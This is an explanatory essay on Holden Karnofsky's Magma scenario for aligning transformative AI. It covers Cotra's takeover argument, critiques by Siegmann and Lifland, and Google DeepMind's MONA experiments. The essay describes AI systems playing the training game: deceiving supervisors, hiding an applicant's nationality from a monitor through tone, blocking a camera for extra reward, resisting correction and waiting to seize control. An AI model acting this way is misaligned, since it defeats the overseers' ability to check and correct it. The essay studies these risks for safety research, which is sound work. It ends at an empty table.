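# The Magma scenario: Holden Karnofsky's account of how a careful lab might align transformative AI developed very soon

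## The scenario and the ideas behind it

The Magma scenario is a thought experiment about a fictional AI company that is close to building an extremely powerful system and wants to do so safely. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, developed it in a series of online essays between August 2022 and March 2023. He took Magma and much of its story from *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022) by Ajeya Cotra, whom he managed at Open Philanthropy. In Cotra's story, the company trains a powerful AI with ordinary care and loses control of it. Karnofsky asked what Magma could do differently with methods that researchers could already describe.

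Transformative AI means AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Both authors mainly have in mind an AI that can do scientific and technical research with little human help, because it would enormously speed up research, including research on AI.

### Magma's position

Karnofsky makes these assumptions:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think that they can build transformative AI within a year. They have not already built it without noticing.
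- They would build it through human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), Cotra's name for training one model on many kinds of task with rewards based on human judgement. Crudely, people give the AI a thumbs up or a thumbs down, a very large number of times.
- Magma has more than six months, but less than two years, before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system.
- Otherwise the world has changed little. AI systems still learn by trial and error, and researchers still know little about what goes on inside them. AI has many commercial uses, but it has not set off explosive economic growth (Karnofsky's mark is 30% a year) or given anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

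The scenario depends heavily on Magma's lead. With no lead, any system Magma held back would reach the world through a competitor, so extra safety work would achieve very little, whereas an unlimited lead would let Magma wait until it was sure. Karnofsky suggests that Magma might have a lead of six months or more because it is well ahead in money, talent or algorithms, or because its closest rivals are about as cautious as it is. By comparison, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the AI company Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. Magma's lead covers only the time until a rival matches its first transformative system. Since Magma will be trying to stay ahead, the scenario could continue well past two years.

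The scenario assumes that transformative AI is a year away in a world much like today's, which implies a very abrupt change (a "fast takeoff"). Karnofsky thinks the real transition will probably be less abrupt, and he names this as a key way the scenario is likely to be wrong. He uses it anyway because one momentous decision is easier to think through than the twentieth decision in a year about whether to release a model slightly more capable, and slightly more dangerous, than the last. He planned to ask later how reality might differ from the scenario. That order seems sensible, though it gives readers reason to be wary of any conclusion that depends on there being a single moment of decision.

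### Nearcasting

Karnofsky calls this approach nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. In *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, he explains that he does this because many actions that help under one theory of the future do harm under another. For example, someone who thinks it matters most who builds transformative AI first will want to help a careful project go faster, while someone who thinks the race itself is the danger will want everybody to slow down and may see that help as making the race worse. Karnofsky calls these the "competition" and "caution" frames. It is very hard to choose between them when the technology may be an unknown number of decades away. Assuming a specific date and training method narrows the question enough to work on it.

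Karnofsky sees other benefits in nearcasting. It provides a baseline for asking how a later or stranger future would differ. Its assumptions are most likely to hold if transformative AI comes soon, which is also when people will have the least time to think once events begin. People who repeat the exercise every few years can also see how their conclusions change, although he does not claim that this amounts to a good feedback loop.

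Karnofsky adapted the term "nearcasting" from "nowcasting", and his example of the latter is FiveThirtyEight's projection of who would win an election held today. One early reader objected that the name makes the method sound more proven than it is. Nowcasters in polling and meteorology have a record of success and find out fairly quickly when they are wrong, but nobody can check the Magma scenario that way. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis" instead.

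The objection seems right about the name but weaker against the method, because Karnofsky claims little for it. He expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight, and he says its conclusions deserve far less trust than good natural science. He defends the method on the grounds that the stakes are very large, few people attempt this kind of analysis, and broad features of the future can be predictable when details are not. For example, we can expect the climate to warm over the coming decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. Readers are left to debate which parts of the Magma story are predictable in this way, and critics have already disputed several of them.

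### Why ordinary training might go wrong

Magma needs special measures only if ordinary training is dangerous, and Cotra argues that it is. She makes three assumptions. First, AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can. Second, HFDT scales far enough that bigger models, trained on harder tasks, eventually do frontier research on their own. Third, the companies make what she calls a naive safety effort, working hard on everyday misbehaviour but taking only the obvious steps against an AI takeover. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She wanted to establish what happens without countermeasures before anyone discussed them, so she treats the race and the naive effort as assumptions rather than forecasts. Karnofsky builds on her argument by keeping HFDT but giving Magma some time and the will to be careful.

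In her story, Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do whatever a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do on their computers. Magma then uses reinforcement learning. Alex attempts tasks in long episodes, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earns more total reward over the episode, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The tasks range from olympiad mathematics and StarCraft to writing software and advising on business. People judge the results or choose an automatic measure, such as the game score. Companies were already using all these techniques in 2022, but Alex is larger than the models of that time and trains on harder and more varied tasks.

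People can only reward work according to how it looks to them. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives the simple example of an AI that has to write software to make a website run faster, but writes software that falsifies the loading times instead. Suppose honest work cuts the loading time from three seconds to two, while tampering with the timer makes the display show one. A supervisor who looks at the display will reward the tampering more. Then suppose that Magma discovers the trick, penalises it, and installs an independent timer on most of its test sites. An AI that has given up tampering and an AI that tampers only where there is no independent timer will get the same reward on most sites, but the one that still tampers will get more on the rest.

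Cotra calls this playing the training game. The AI has other aims but behaves well because that earns reward, and it knowingly goes against what people intend wherever that earns more. To do this, it must understand that it is a model in training, who is judging it, and what they tend to get wrong. Cotra expects a model capable of AI research to find all this obvious, since its work would include training models much like itself. The opportunities to gain by deceiving people can be subtler than a rigged timer. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex had worked out how the solar system is arranged, it would probably get more reward for lying about it than for telling the truth. Magma's staff presumably also hold some mistaken beliefs, and they do not know which ones.

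She considers the obvious remedies, such as hiring more thoughtful judges, asking Alex to explain its choices, training it on more varied situations, and setting traps that penalise bad behaviour. She expects these to work well enough for a commercial product. Alex would stop deleting codebases and insulting customers, and eventually no test Magma could devise would catch it misbehaving. But each remedy changes which behaviour earns the most reward, and a model that plays the training game adapts to the change. If better judges make fewer errors, Alex learns to exploit the errors that remain. In her view, honesty can at best earn as much reward as gaming the training, and only if Alex never encounters a training situation where it could see that deceiving someone would earn more.

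While Magma keeps Alex in the laboratory, the harm is modest, like that of employees who flatter their bosses or massage their figures. The danger comes when Magma deploys hundreds of thousands of copies to do research in the outside world. Its staff would soon lose track of the details and would have to reward crude results such as rising profits. At some point the copies could get more reward by taking control of whatever determines it than by pleasing people. Cotra thinks a model with goals other than reward would probably also favour taking control, because most goals are easier to pursue when nobody can retrain you. If Magma caught and penalised a premature attempt, the model might learn to wait for a better opportunity.

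The argument is open to challenge where it moves from what earns reward to what a model learns. When Cotra writes that Alex is "incentivized" to play the game, she means that doing so would earn it more reward, and she treats whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question. Some people have told her that honesty or obedience might be simpler and more natural for a network to learn, and might survive even if they earned somewhat less reward. She replies that it would be rash to count on a training method being powerful enough to produce a transformative model yet too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more. This is a good answer as long as honesty often and predictably earns less reward. It is weaker where supervisors make few mistakes that a model could exploit. Cotra still leans towards expecting gaming in that case, but says that defending the claim is beyond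 the scope of her essay. Much of what Karnofsky proposes for Magma aims to make such mistakes rare.

Observing the model's behaviour will not easily settle the matter either. If researchers train out one kind of misbehaviour and then see less of the others, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests. Magma could stage a fake opportunity to seize power and see what Alex does, but Alex might suspect that it is fake. Cotra relays alignment researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that a model could wait for a sign too hard for its trainers to fake, such as someone factoring an extremely large number.

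Cotra does not think events are likely to unfold in exactly this way. She expects slower progress, more specialised models, and no clear separation between the laboratory and the outside world. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5% and thought the sooner it came, the more its development would resemble her story.

### Two ways to fail

If the argument is even roughly right, Magma faces two risks, which Karnofsky calls action risk and inaction risk. Action risk is the risk that Magma causes a catastrophe by deploying a powerful AI with aims of its own. Inaction risk is the risk that Magma holds back and a less careful actor deploys such an AI instead. More testing reduces action risk, but it also uses up Magma's lead, so at some point it increases inaction risk.

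Not building the model is therefore an incomplete answer within the scenario, because the world might be no safer if Magma shut its model down. Any company could use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything, since it can always point to a worse company. Karnofsky guards against this only in part, by stipulating that Magma is careful and has time. Both risks concern misaligned AI. People might also misuse a perfectly obedient system, a risk Karnofsky takes seriously but says much less about.

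### The series and its author

Karnofsky introduced nearcasting in August 2022 and published the central post the same month. It asks how Magma might align its AI: how to reward it accurately, how to prepare it for unfamiliar situations, what limits to put on it, and how to set AIs to check one another. A further post in 2022 took up the deployment problem, meaning how to use safe AI, and when, so that less careful actors do not cause a catastrophe. For this he invented a second institution, IAIA, an international agency that tracks dangerous AI projects and can press governments to stop them. He also retold the case for worrying in plainer language on Cold Takes, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*

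On 13 January 2023 Karnofsky published *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, the failure story of the series, in which nobody is especially wicked. Companies begin with customer service bots that sometimes give false or offensive answers, and they train the bots until they stop. Later their AIs do much of the research, and some of them fake data to make new algorithms look better, or steal money when asked to make it. The companies train against this too, and recorded incidents fall. One employee worries that the AIs are only getting better at not being caught. A colleague replies that the incident records are the only real data they have, and that if they slow down, a competitor will not. Deployment continues until AIs run companies and then countries, and people no longer have any say.

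Karnofsky offers the story as something to visualise and expects its details to be wrong, so it adds little to the argument for risk. It is useful for showing how a firm could respond to every warning sign and still fail. Cold Takes lists several things that might have changed the ending, including a "successful, careful" AI project, months ahead of its competitors, that puts its money, its best people and its AIs into safety research. Magma more or less fits that description. Karnofsky admits that being successful and being careful are in tension, because a company that uses its lead to be cautious may lose that lead.

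Karnofsky had also promised some stylised success stories. *Success without dignity*, the last post of the series, from March 2023, links to two and considers how the world might avoid catastrophe largely by luck.

The ideas predate the series. Cotra names Christiano as the person who most influenced her views on alignment, and says that Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, introduced her to many of the key arguments. Karnofsky built on her essay, and so indirectly on their ideas. He also thanks both men for detailed comments on drafts of the deployment post.

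Karnofsky has changed jobs since writing the scenario. In 2023 he took leave as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and then became its director of AI strategy, according to the encyclopaedia article *Holden Karnofsky*. In 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, according to a profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, as a company spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2025), and was still there in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* He works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk as its models grow more capable. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once sat on OpenAI's board. Readers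 should know that he has close ties to a company in something like Magma's position, though this doesn't count against his arguments.

Karnofsky has since told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that AI safety, which for years meant theorising or trying to persuade people to care, now has practical jobs for people with almost any skill. He wrote the Magma posts in the earlier period, when he could mostly only guess how a capable model would respond to the training he described.

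## Deciding what the AI is for and what limits to put on it

Magma has to decide what it wants an AI to do before it can judge whether the AI is safe enough. Karnofsky would have the early systems work mostly on the dangers of AI. Their main job would be alignment research, meaning research on how to make AI behave as people intend, so that Magma can make its next, more powerful system safer. In the Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he also suggests having AIs patch security holes that a dangerous AI might exploit and produce convincing demonstrations of the risks.

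AIs might help rivals coordinate too. Companies that distrust one another could agree to let each other's AIs check their projects for signs of danger, ideally using AIs that report only what is relevant. Charlotte Siegmann and Eli Lifland, who wrote a detailed response to Karnofsky's plan, add that an AI could advise Magma on strategy and mediate between it and others. Once Magma has a powerful and reliably aligned system, that system could also help track and counter dangerous projects elsewhere, according to *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, a summary of Karnofsky's post on deployment.

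These jobs call for very different amounts of trust. Magma's engineers can test a security patch before installing it, but they cannot easily test advice on whether to release the next model, and an AI adviser with aims of its own could do a lot of damage.

Using AI for alignment research carries a further risk, because an AI that can do this research can probably also work out how to make AI more powerful. Karnofsky admits this and says we would have to hope that the leading developers put safety research first until they can make the more powerful systems safe. Siegmann and Lifland count such advances as a downside of the AI, since they might lead to dangerous systems sooner and leave Magma less time.

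### The traits Magma wants

Karnofsky's plan looks for value-alignment, honesty, corrigibility and legibility. Siegmann and Lifland add differential capability and robustness, and define the six roughly as follows:

- Value-alignment: the AI pursues the objectives people would want it to pursue if they fully understood its actions and reasoning.
- Honesty: it tells people what it really believes.
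- Corrigibility: people can correct its objectives, which in practice means that it lets them change it or shut it down.
- Legibility: people can easily follow its reasoning.
- Differential capability: it is good at the particular things Magma needs done.
- Robustness: it keeps the other five traits in situations nobody foresaw.

All of these come in degrees. An AI might be honest only with users who want honesty, honest with nearly everyone, or honest in a way that people can verify. Verifiable honesty is by far the most useful to Magma and probably the hardest to get, because an AI that plays the training game can seem just as honest.

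Suppose Magma's staff ask an AI 1,000 questions and reward the answers they believe to be true. The staff are wrong about 20 of the questions, and the AI knows it. The AI earns 980 rewards if it says what it believes and all 1,000 if it says what the staff will believe. The staff see the same answers to 980 questions either way, and they think the honest answers to the other 20 are mistakes. Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares this difficulty to Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use.

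Corrigibility is hard to test for a similar reason. Magma can order an AI to shut down and reward it for obeying, but an AI that plays the training game would also obey as long as it expected resistance to fail. The staff want to know what the AI would do if they were no longer in control, but they run every test while they still are. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to decide how much power to give each daughter before he gave up the throne.

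### Three possible targets

Siegmann and Lifland describe three kinds of AI system Magma might aim for. Which traits the AI needs depends on the kind Magma chooses.

The most ambitious option is an AI that people could trust with full control of the future. It would need value-alignment that holds up in new situations and enough capability to stop misaligned rivals. Siegmann and Lifland think such an AI would keep people safe from an existential catastrophe unless somebody misused it. Honesty and legibility would then matter only because they help Magma build and check the AI. Siegmann and Lifland even suggest that the AI might sometimes do better to deceive a hostile AI, or to deceive its own supervisors for their good. That seems a serious drawback for Magma, because its staff would find it very hard to tell whether an AI was deceiving them for their own good or for its own ends.

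A more modest target is a correctable AI. Its values can be somewhat wrong as long as Magma knows this and the AI accepts correction. People, perhaps with the help of other AIs, would check on it continually and sometimes correct or reverse its actions. Corrigibility is essential, while honesty and legibility help Magma find out how wrong the AI's values are. This target seems to leave the most room for error of the three, but only for actions that people can reverse. They couldn't reverse, for example, the AI giving a rival's agent the password to Magma's servers.

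Magma could also build an AI that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle. This AI needs to be legible and to have no goal beyond answering as well as it can. It also needs to be genuinely honest, because its answers are all it contributes. It mostly doesn't need good values of its own, because people decide what to do with the answers. But people also have to carry out the work, which uses up some of Magma's lead.

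Siegmann and Lifland point out that any of these could be a step toward another. Magma might use an oracle for alignment research, then build an AI it could trust with more. They suggest that Magma decide what it is ultimately aiming for and work back to the traits its AI needs, which seems more useful than asking for an "aligned" AI in general.

### When the traits conflict

Making an AI better in one respect can make it worse in another. Siegmann and Lifland give the example of making one of the less advanced systems 100 times less capable to make it twice as legible. They think this might not be worthwhile, because the AI would help much less.

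Whether they are right depends on what limits Magma's progress. Legibility helps most when the AI produces far more than the staff can check. Suppose the AI proposes 500 experiments a week and the staff have time to understand and check ten. After the trade, it proposes five and the staff can check twenty, so they check all five, half as many as before. If the AI had started with 2,000 proposals a week, the trade would leave it with twenty, and the staff would check all of them, twice as many as before.

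This treats capability as the amount of work an AI does. If capability instead means how hard a problem the AI can solve, an AI 100 times less capable might propose nothing worth checking, however clearly it explained itself. Siegmann and Lifland give no scale for either quantity, so their numbers are best read as a warning against giving up too much for a desirable trait. They add that this probably makes no practical difference, because existing labs invest so little in safety.

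### Deliberately limited AI

Karnofsky hopes Magma can make its early systems safer by limiting them. A narrow AI might be able to help with alignment research but understand too little about human psychology to manipulate anyone. A short-sighted (or "myopic") AI might want more power only within the next few hours, so it would have no reason to behave well now in the hope of gaining power later. An unambitious AI might have unintended aims but be able to satisfy them easily, which could make it behave oddly without leading it to fight humanity for control.

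Siegmann and Lifland list other limits. Magma could let an AI make plans but not carry them out, or train it to observe constraints such as obeying people. It could use the previous generation of model instead of the newest, or keep the AI from learning much about its own situation. They suspect several of these limits are promising only in combination. Short-sightedness may not achieve much alone, but it might make deception and collusion less likely in an AI that is also narrow or weak.

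A limited AI may be too weak for the work Magma needs, so Karnofsky suggests combining many limited AIs. One might be slow and thorough, considering hundreds of possibilities for a single line of code. Magma could train a faster AI to imitate the lines the slow one settles on, and train others to summarise the work and divide up the tasks. The team could be much more powerful than any of its members. Karnofsky notes that it could also be more dangerous, so Magma would have to test the team as well as the individual AIs.

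Karnofsky guesses that people will eventually be able to build very powerful AIs whose limits make them relatively safe, and that AIs without limits will be more powerful still. Magma's lead lets it accept less powerful AIs for a while.

### Rewarding the plan or the result

Of these limits, Karnofsky and Lifland disagree most about process-based training, which means rewarding an AI for steps or plans that people approve, whatever the results. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky contrasts two instructions for an AI that writes code. One is to write what a particular person would write in its place. The other is to write whatever achieves a given goal, including things much better than a person could come up with. The second instruction encourages the AI to do anything that works, so it leaves much more room for behaviour nobody expected.

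Karnofsky argues, in a passage Siegmann and Lifland quote, that process-based training leaves an AI far fewer ways to cheat. In the example of the AI that falsified a website's loading times, if Magma rewards the displayed time, the AI can gain by tampering with anything that affects the display. If Magma instead has an engineer read the proposed code and approve or reject it, tampering earns no reward unless it gets past the engineer. The AI then has to fool one fairly simple procedure, in which a person reads a plan and registers approval, and Magma can concentrate on making that procedure reliable.

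Lifland doubts that the procedure is that hard to fool. Magma wants AIs that are better than their supervisors at the task, so the supervisors will struggle to check the reasoning. Rewarding an AI for plans that look good gives it a strong incentive to make its plans look good, just as rewarding results does for results. He also expects process-based AIs to be much less capable, particularly where people try to break hard thinking into steps simple enough to check. He thinks it seems impossible to combine a million chess players rated 1500 into something that beats one player rated 2800. (The best players are rated a little above 2800. By the standard rating formula, a single 1500 player would score about one point in 1,800 games against a 2800 player.) He thinks much of a strong player's skill is intuition that nobody can easily break into steps.

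Getting models to reason in explicit steps already made them better at some tasks, and he would gladly use process-based AIs for simpler work. For very advanced AIs, though, he prefers other limits, such as narrow tasks or a ban on carrying out plans. The forum post *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* is more optimistic and suggests that process-based methods could plausibly reach superhuman performance.

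### A test of short-sighted training

Karnofsky and Lifland had few experiments to go on when they wrote. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have since tested a method that combines short-sighted training with approval of plans. They wanted to prevent an AI from learning multi-step tricks, such as weakening a test now to pass it later.

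In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to choose the action with the highest total of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards it can expect at later steps, and γ is a number no greater than one that makes distant rewards count for less. An early action can therefore pay off by making later rewards easier to get. Under MONA, the AI learns to maximise only

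r₀ + A

where A is a supervisor's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The AI can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that seem sensible to the supervisor. A must not depend on what actually happens afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three artificial settings that rewarded cheating. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to one point for how correct and valid another model judged the tests to be, and up to one more depending on how many its code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers trained each version ten times.

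The same kind of model also approved or rejected invented loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet its average penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well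 as possible without using nationality.

The third setting was a grid on which an agent earned one point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push in both and collect a second point, enough to offset up to 100 extra moves if we ignore discounting. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. The researchers also made the supervisor's estimates less accurate. The agent then had to look further ahead to do the job well, but even with very inaccurate estimates, the researchers could find a planning distance that gave good performance without the cheating.

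These results support Karnofsky, with the important qualification that judging each step was not enough while the models could still benefit at one step from what they had done at an earlier one. Even the models that cheated in the programming and loan settings received a reward for each step. The source of the approval also mattered. When the researchers varied the loan experiment by basing approval on the decision that an unchanging copy of the model went on to make, the model again learned to pass on the nationality.

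### What remains of Lifland's objections

These experiments don't resolve Lifland's worry about plans that merely look good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now, for instance by convincing a human rater that a bad action will turn out well. The method cannot stop a model from flattering a user in a single reply, and it could not stop the programming model from writing code that simply contained the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually spot a trick more easily when it takes only one step, and that developers should make each step the largest piece of work they can evaluate accurately. This is sensible, but the method gives Magma little help if no useful piece of the work is simple enough for its staff to judge.

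The training removes one incentive for long-term schemes, but a model might still pursue them because of aims it acquired in some other way.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to limit an AI's capability, because the AI would miss strategies that people do not understand in advance. Their example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder, but recognised it as brilliant after the game. A supervisor who rewarded only moves that looked promising would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. The researchers still think MONA could outperform both people and AIs that only imitate them. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they would first try closer monitoring.

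Lifland's chess example is weaker than it looks, because Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by combining an enormous number of fairly simple judgements about positions. Chess did break down into simple parts, though far too many for a person to check. Chess and Go are also where Magma would least need process-based training, because the rules determine who has won, so a surprising strategy that wins is a good one. Nobody has a reliable way to score alignment research, so a surprising strategy that earns a high reward there may just have exploited a mistake in the scoring. If its AI never learned such strategies, Magma might lose little that it could safely have used.

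But supervisors are likely to find plans hardest to judge in alignment research, which makes Lifland's other objection more serious there. The experiments cannot settle how much this matters, because the language models in them took only two steps on short tasks. Magma would ask its AIs for research that might take a person weeks, and its staff would have to approve each step without knowing whether the research would work.

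## Rewarding the behaviour that is wanted

Whether Magma rewards plans or results, somebody has to judge them, and the AI will learn from bad judgements as well as good ones. Karnofsky therefore emphasises accurate reinforcement, which means rewarding what people want rather than what merely looks good to the supervisor. The supervisor is everyone and everything that decides rewards in training, including any AI tools the staff use. He thinks the danger grows with an AI's ability to improve its performance by deceiving, manipulating or overpowering the supervisor. If Magma's AI almost never had such an opportunity, it would gain little by playing the training game.

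### How a mistake becomes a lesson in deception

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky uses himself as an example of a flawed judge. He once argued in a post that gender relations before agriculture seem to have been bad. Suppose he was wrong, and when he asks an AI in training about this, it answers with strong evidence that early societies had excellent gender equality. Feeling defensive, he marks the answer as bad. The AI tries again, says that gender relations were bad, and gets a good mark.

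Training has now made the AI slightly more likely to say what Karnofsky believes instead of what it believes itself. One mark like this may have little effect, but over thousands of questions the AI is learning a general rule for earning good marks. Two rules fit most of what it sees. One is to answer honestly, accurately and helpfully, and the other is to work out what the judge will think is correct and say that. In the long run training favours the second rule, because it earns better marks wherever the judge is wrong.

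More accurate marking shrinks this advantage but doesn't reverse it. If Magma's staff were wrong about two questions in 1,000 instead of 20, telling them what they believe would earn only two more rewards than telling the truth. It is an open question whether training would find and keep a complicated rule for so small a gain, and a lot of Karnofsky's hope depends on the answer.

A judge's mistakes do harm when they are predictable. If a judge hit the wrong button at random on 2% of answers, the AI could not learn to exploit the errors, because it could not tell which answers would get the wrong mark. But people make many predictable mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for very capable AI, lists several. People tend to favour answers that agree with their own beliefs, which can teach a model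 to flatter them. Tired or careless raters may assume that a longer answer is better, and a model can learn to pad its answers. A model can learn to exploit such mistakes without understanding psychology. Cold Takes mentions a robot in training to grasp objects, which learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only looked as if it was holding something.

Karnofsky imagines auditing his own judgments by sending every hundredth answer to a panel and penalising the AI if the panel finds that it has been exploiting his errors. He objects that the AI would then be rewarded for whatever seems good to the panel. This is true, but a panel should make fewer mistakes than a single judge, and probably less predictable ones. By March 2023 he was more hopeful. He thought even basic audits might make it hard for an AI of roughly human ability to fool its supervisors, so training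 might not favour attempts to do so.

### Would the AI learn the more complicated rule?

Some of Cotra's readers had suggested that training might settle on honesty because it is simpler. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky replies that honesty isn't all that simple. People want something like an AI that behaves as they would wish if they understood everything it could see, and this may be harder to learn than doing whatever they reward. He also argues that even if honesty is simpler, sufficiently capable systems will find the extra complication worthwhile, much as employees who want good reviews usually form some idea of how their manager judges them.

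He later gave more weight to the opposite possibility. An AI that has first learned to predict huge amounts of human writing may already have a concept like "do what the supervisor is hoping I'll do", and fairly little reinforcement learning might then be enough to get it to act on that concept. He found it encouraging that the most capable models of early 2023 had been trained a great deal on prediction and very little with reinforcement learning. He guessed that this balance would get worse, and companies have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning.

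A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Cold Takes essay objected that mistakes in training are not enough to produce a deceptive AI. The AI must also start out fairly inclined towards dangerous, goal-directed behaviour, or training would not settle on it. The commenter called this an assumption of "malign priors". If the inclination were too strong, the commenter would expect developers to fail even against ordinary gaming, in which a model pushes up a measure that no longer tracks what people want, without deceiving anyone. It isn't obvious that the inclination will be weak enough for AIs to avoid ordinary gaming but still strong enough for them to deceive.

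The commenter is right that the argument depends on an assumption about which rules an AI will learn. Karnofsky openly assumes that it will learn whichever rule performs best, however sophisticated. But the second part of the objection looks less reassuring now than when the essay appeared, because developers do struggle with ordinary reward gaming.

### Breaking work into parts that people can judge

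Magma wants research from its AI that its staff could not produce and may not be able to evaluate. Task decomposition, which splits a hard task or judgement into easier ones, may help. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes legal contracts thousands of pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a whole contract. But if another AI points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a lawyer can quickly decide whether the criticism is right.

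In iterated amplification, which Christiano and others proposed in 2018, a person divides a hard question into easier ones, has AIs answer those, and combines the answers. The combined answer then helps to train the AI. As the AI improves, it can answer harder sub-questions, so the person can take on harder questions too. Karnofsky suggests a version of this idea in which a fast AI learns to imitate the work of a slower, more thorough one.

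Recursive reward modelling, also from 2018, applies the idea to rewards. A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate new work, so that training can continue without a person looking at every attempt. Developers first train AIs to do tasks simple enough for people to rate. Those AIs then help with harder tasks, including rating the work, and the process repeats.

For the contract, lawyers might first rate an AI that summarises single clauses, since they can easily compare a summary with its clause. They could then use its summaries to rate a second AI that looks for clauses that contradict each other, and use both AIs to help them rate a third that drafts whole contracts. The lawyers never read thousands of pages, but if every stage works, the drafting AI gets roughly the rewards it would have got from a lawyer who had read everything and thought hard about it.

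According to Shah and colleagues, the difficulty is deciding which simpler problems to train the helpers on. Alignment research does not come divided into parts the way a contract is divided into clauses, and Magma's staff may not know which small questions would settle whether an idea is good.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose a verdict depends on 100 answers and each is 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This count is pessimistic because many wrong answers would not change the verdict, but an AI that knew where the errors tended to fall could exploit them. Siegmann and Lifland point to an early experiment in evaluating arguments one step at a time. The experimenters called their method brittle even for arguments with one to five steps.

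Lifland doubts that anyone can break a strong chess player's intuition into steps, and the same doubt applies here. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about AIs that act on statistical patterns with no short explanation in words. A helper cannot explain such a reason to the supervisor, who must then either trust the AI or penalise what may be its best work. Some researchers would therefore accept flawed rewards and change the training so that a model learns what its supervisors meant, even where they marked it wrongly. Nobody has a good theory of how to do this reliably. Shah and colleagues also consider this approach, but they are more hopeful about improving the rewards.

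People may also rely too much on the helpers. A rater who gets a persuasive explanation with every answer might agree each time, and the reward would then reflect the helper's assessment instead of the rater's. Magma would have to design the help so that its staff still use their own judgement. It could also have people and AIs rate the same work separately and combine the ratings, or send each item to whichever is better at judging it.

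### What companies might do for commercial reasons

All this costs time and money. Karnofsky thinks a fairly moderate investment could conceivably make rewards highly accurate, and that companies might pay for it even if they gave no thought to an AI takeover. Customers will not be happy for long with software that only appears to work. Companies also want to avoid lawsuits, and Karnofsky says this gives them a reason to search hard for situations in which their models misbehave.

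These motives are strong for faults that customers notice but much weaker for the hidden faults that worry Karnofsky most. If a client catches an AI accountant embezzling money, the developer has every reason to fix it, but a client who never discovers the theft will give the accountant a good review.

Magma's alignment research also has no ordinary customer. The buyer of a faulty website may notice the fault within days, but Magma might find out that its AI's safety research was subtly wrong only after using that research to train a more powerful system. Commercial pressure could well give Magma good general methods for rating AI work, but it would not push Magma to rate safety research accurately, even though accuracy matters most there.

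### Punishing hidden misbehaviour more heavily

Even with good helpers, Magma will miss some deception. Karnofsky suggests compensating by penalising the AI far more for kinds of misbehaviour that are hard to detect. Governments do something similar when they set large fines for offences they rarely catch. He argues that even a small rise in the chance of catching deception could then make it much less worthwhile, so Magma would not need to catch every case.

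Siegmann and Lifland are not convinced. They treat the AI as choosing whichever action has the higher expected reward, and they point out that a supervisor who punishes suspected deception will sometimes punish honest work by mistake. The following numbers are purely illustrative:

- Deception that the supervisor misses earns 2.
- Honest work that the supervisor recognises as honest earns 1.
- Refusing the task earns 0.
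- Anything the supervisor judges to be deceptive costs the AI a penalty of k.

Let p be the detection rate, the share of deceptive actions that the supervisor identifies. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of honest actions that the supervisor wrongly judges to be deceptive. The expected rewards are then:

deception: 2(1 − p) − kp

honest work: (1 − f) − kf

Honest work comes out ahead of deception when

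k(p − f) > 2(1 − p) − (1 − f)

The penalty k must also be less than (1 − f)/f for honest work to earn more than refusing. Above that limit, deception may still earn more than either.

| Detection rate p | False-alarm rate f | Honest work beats deception if k exceeds | Refusing beats honest work if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
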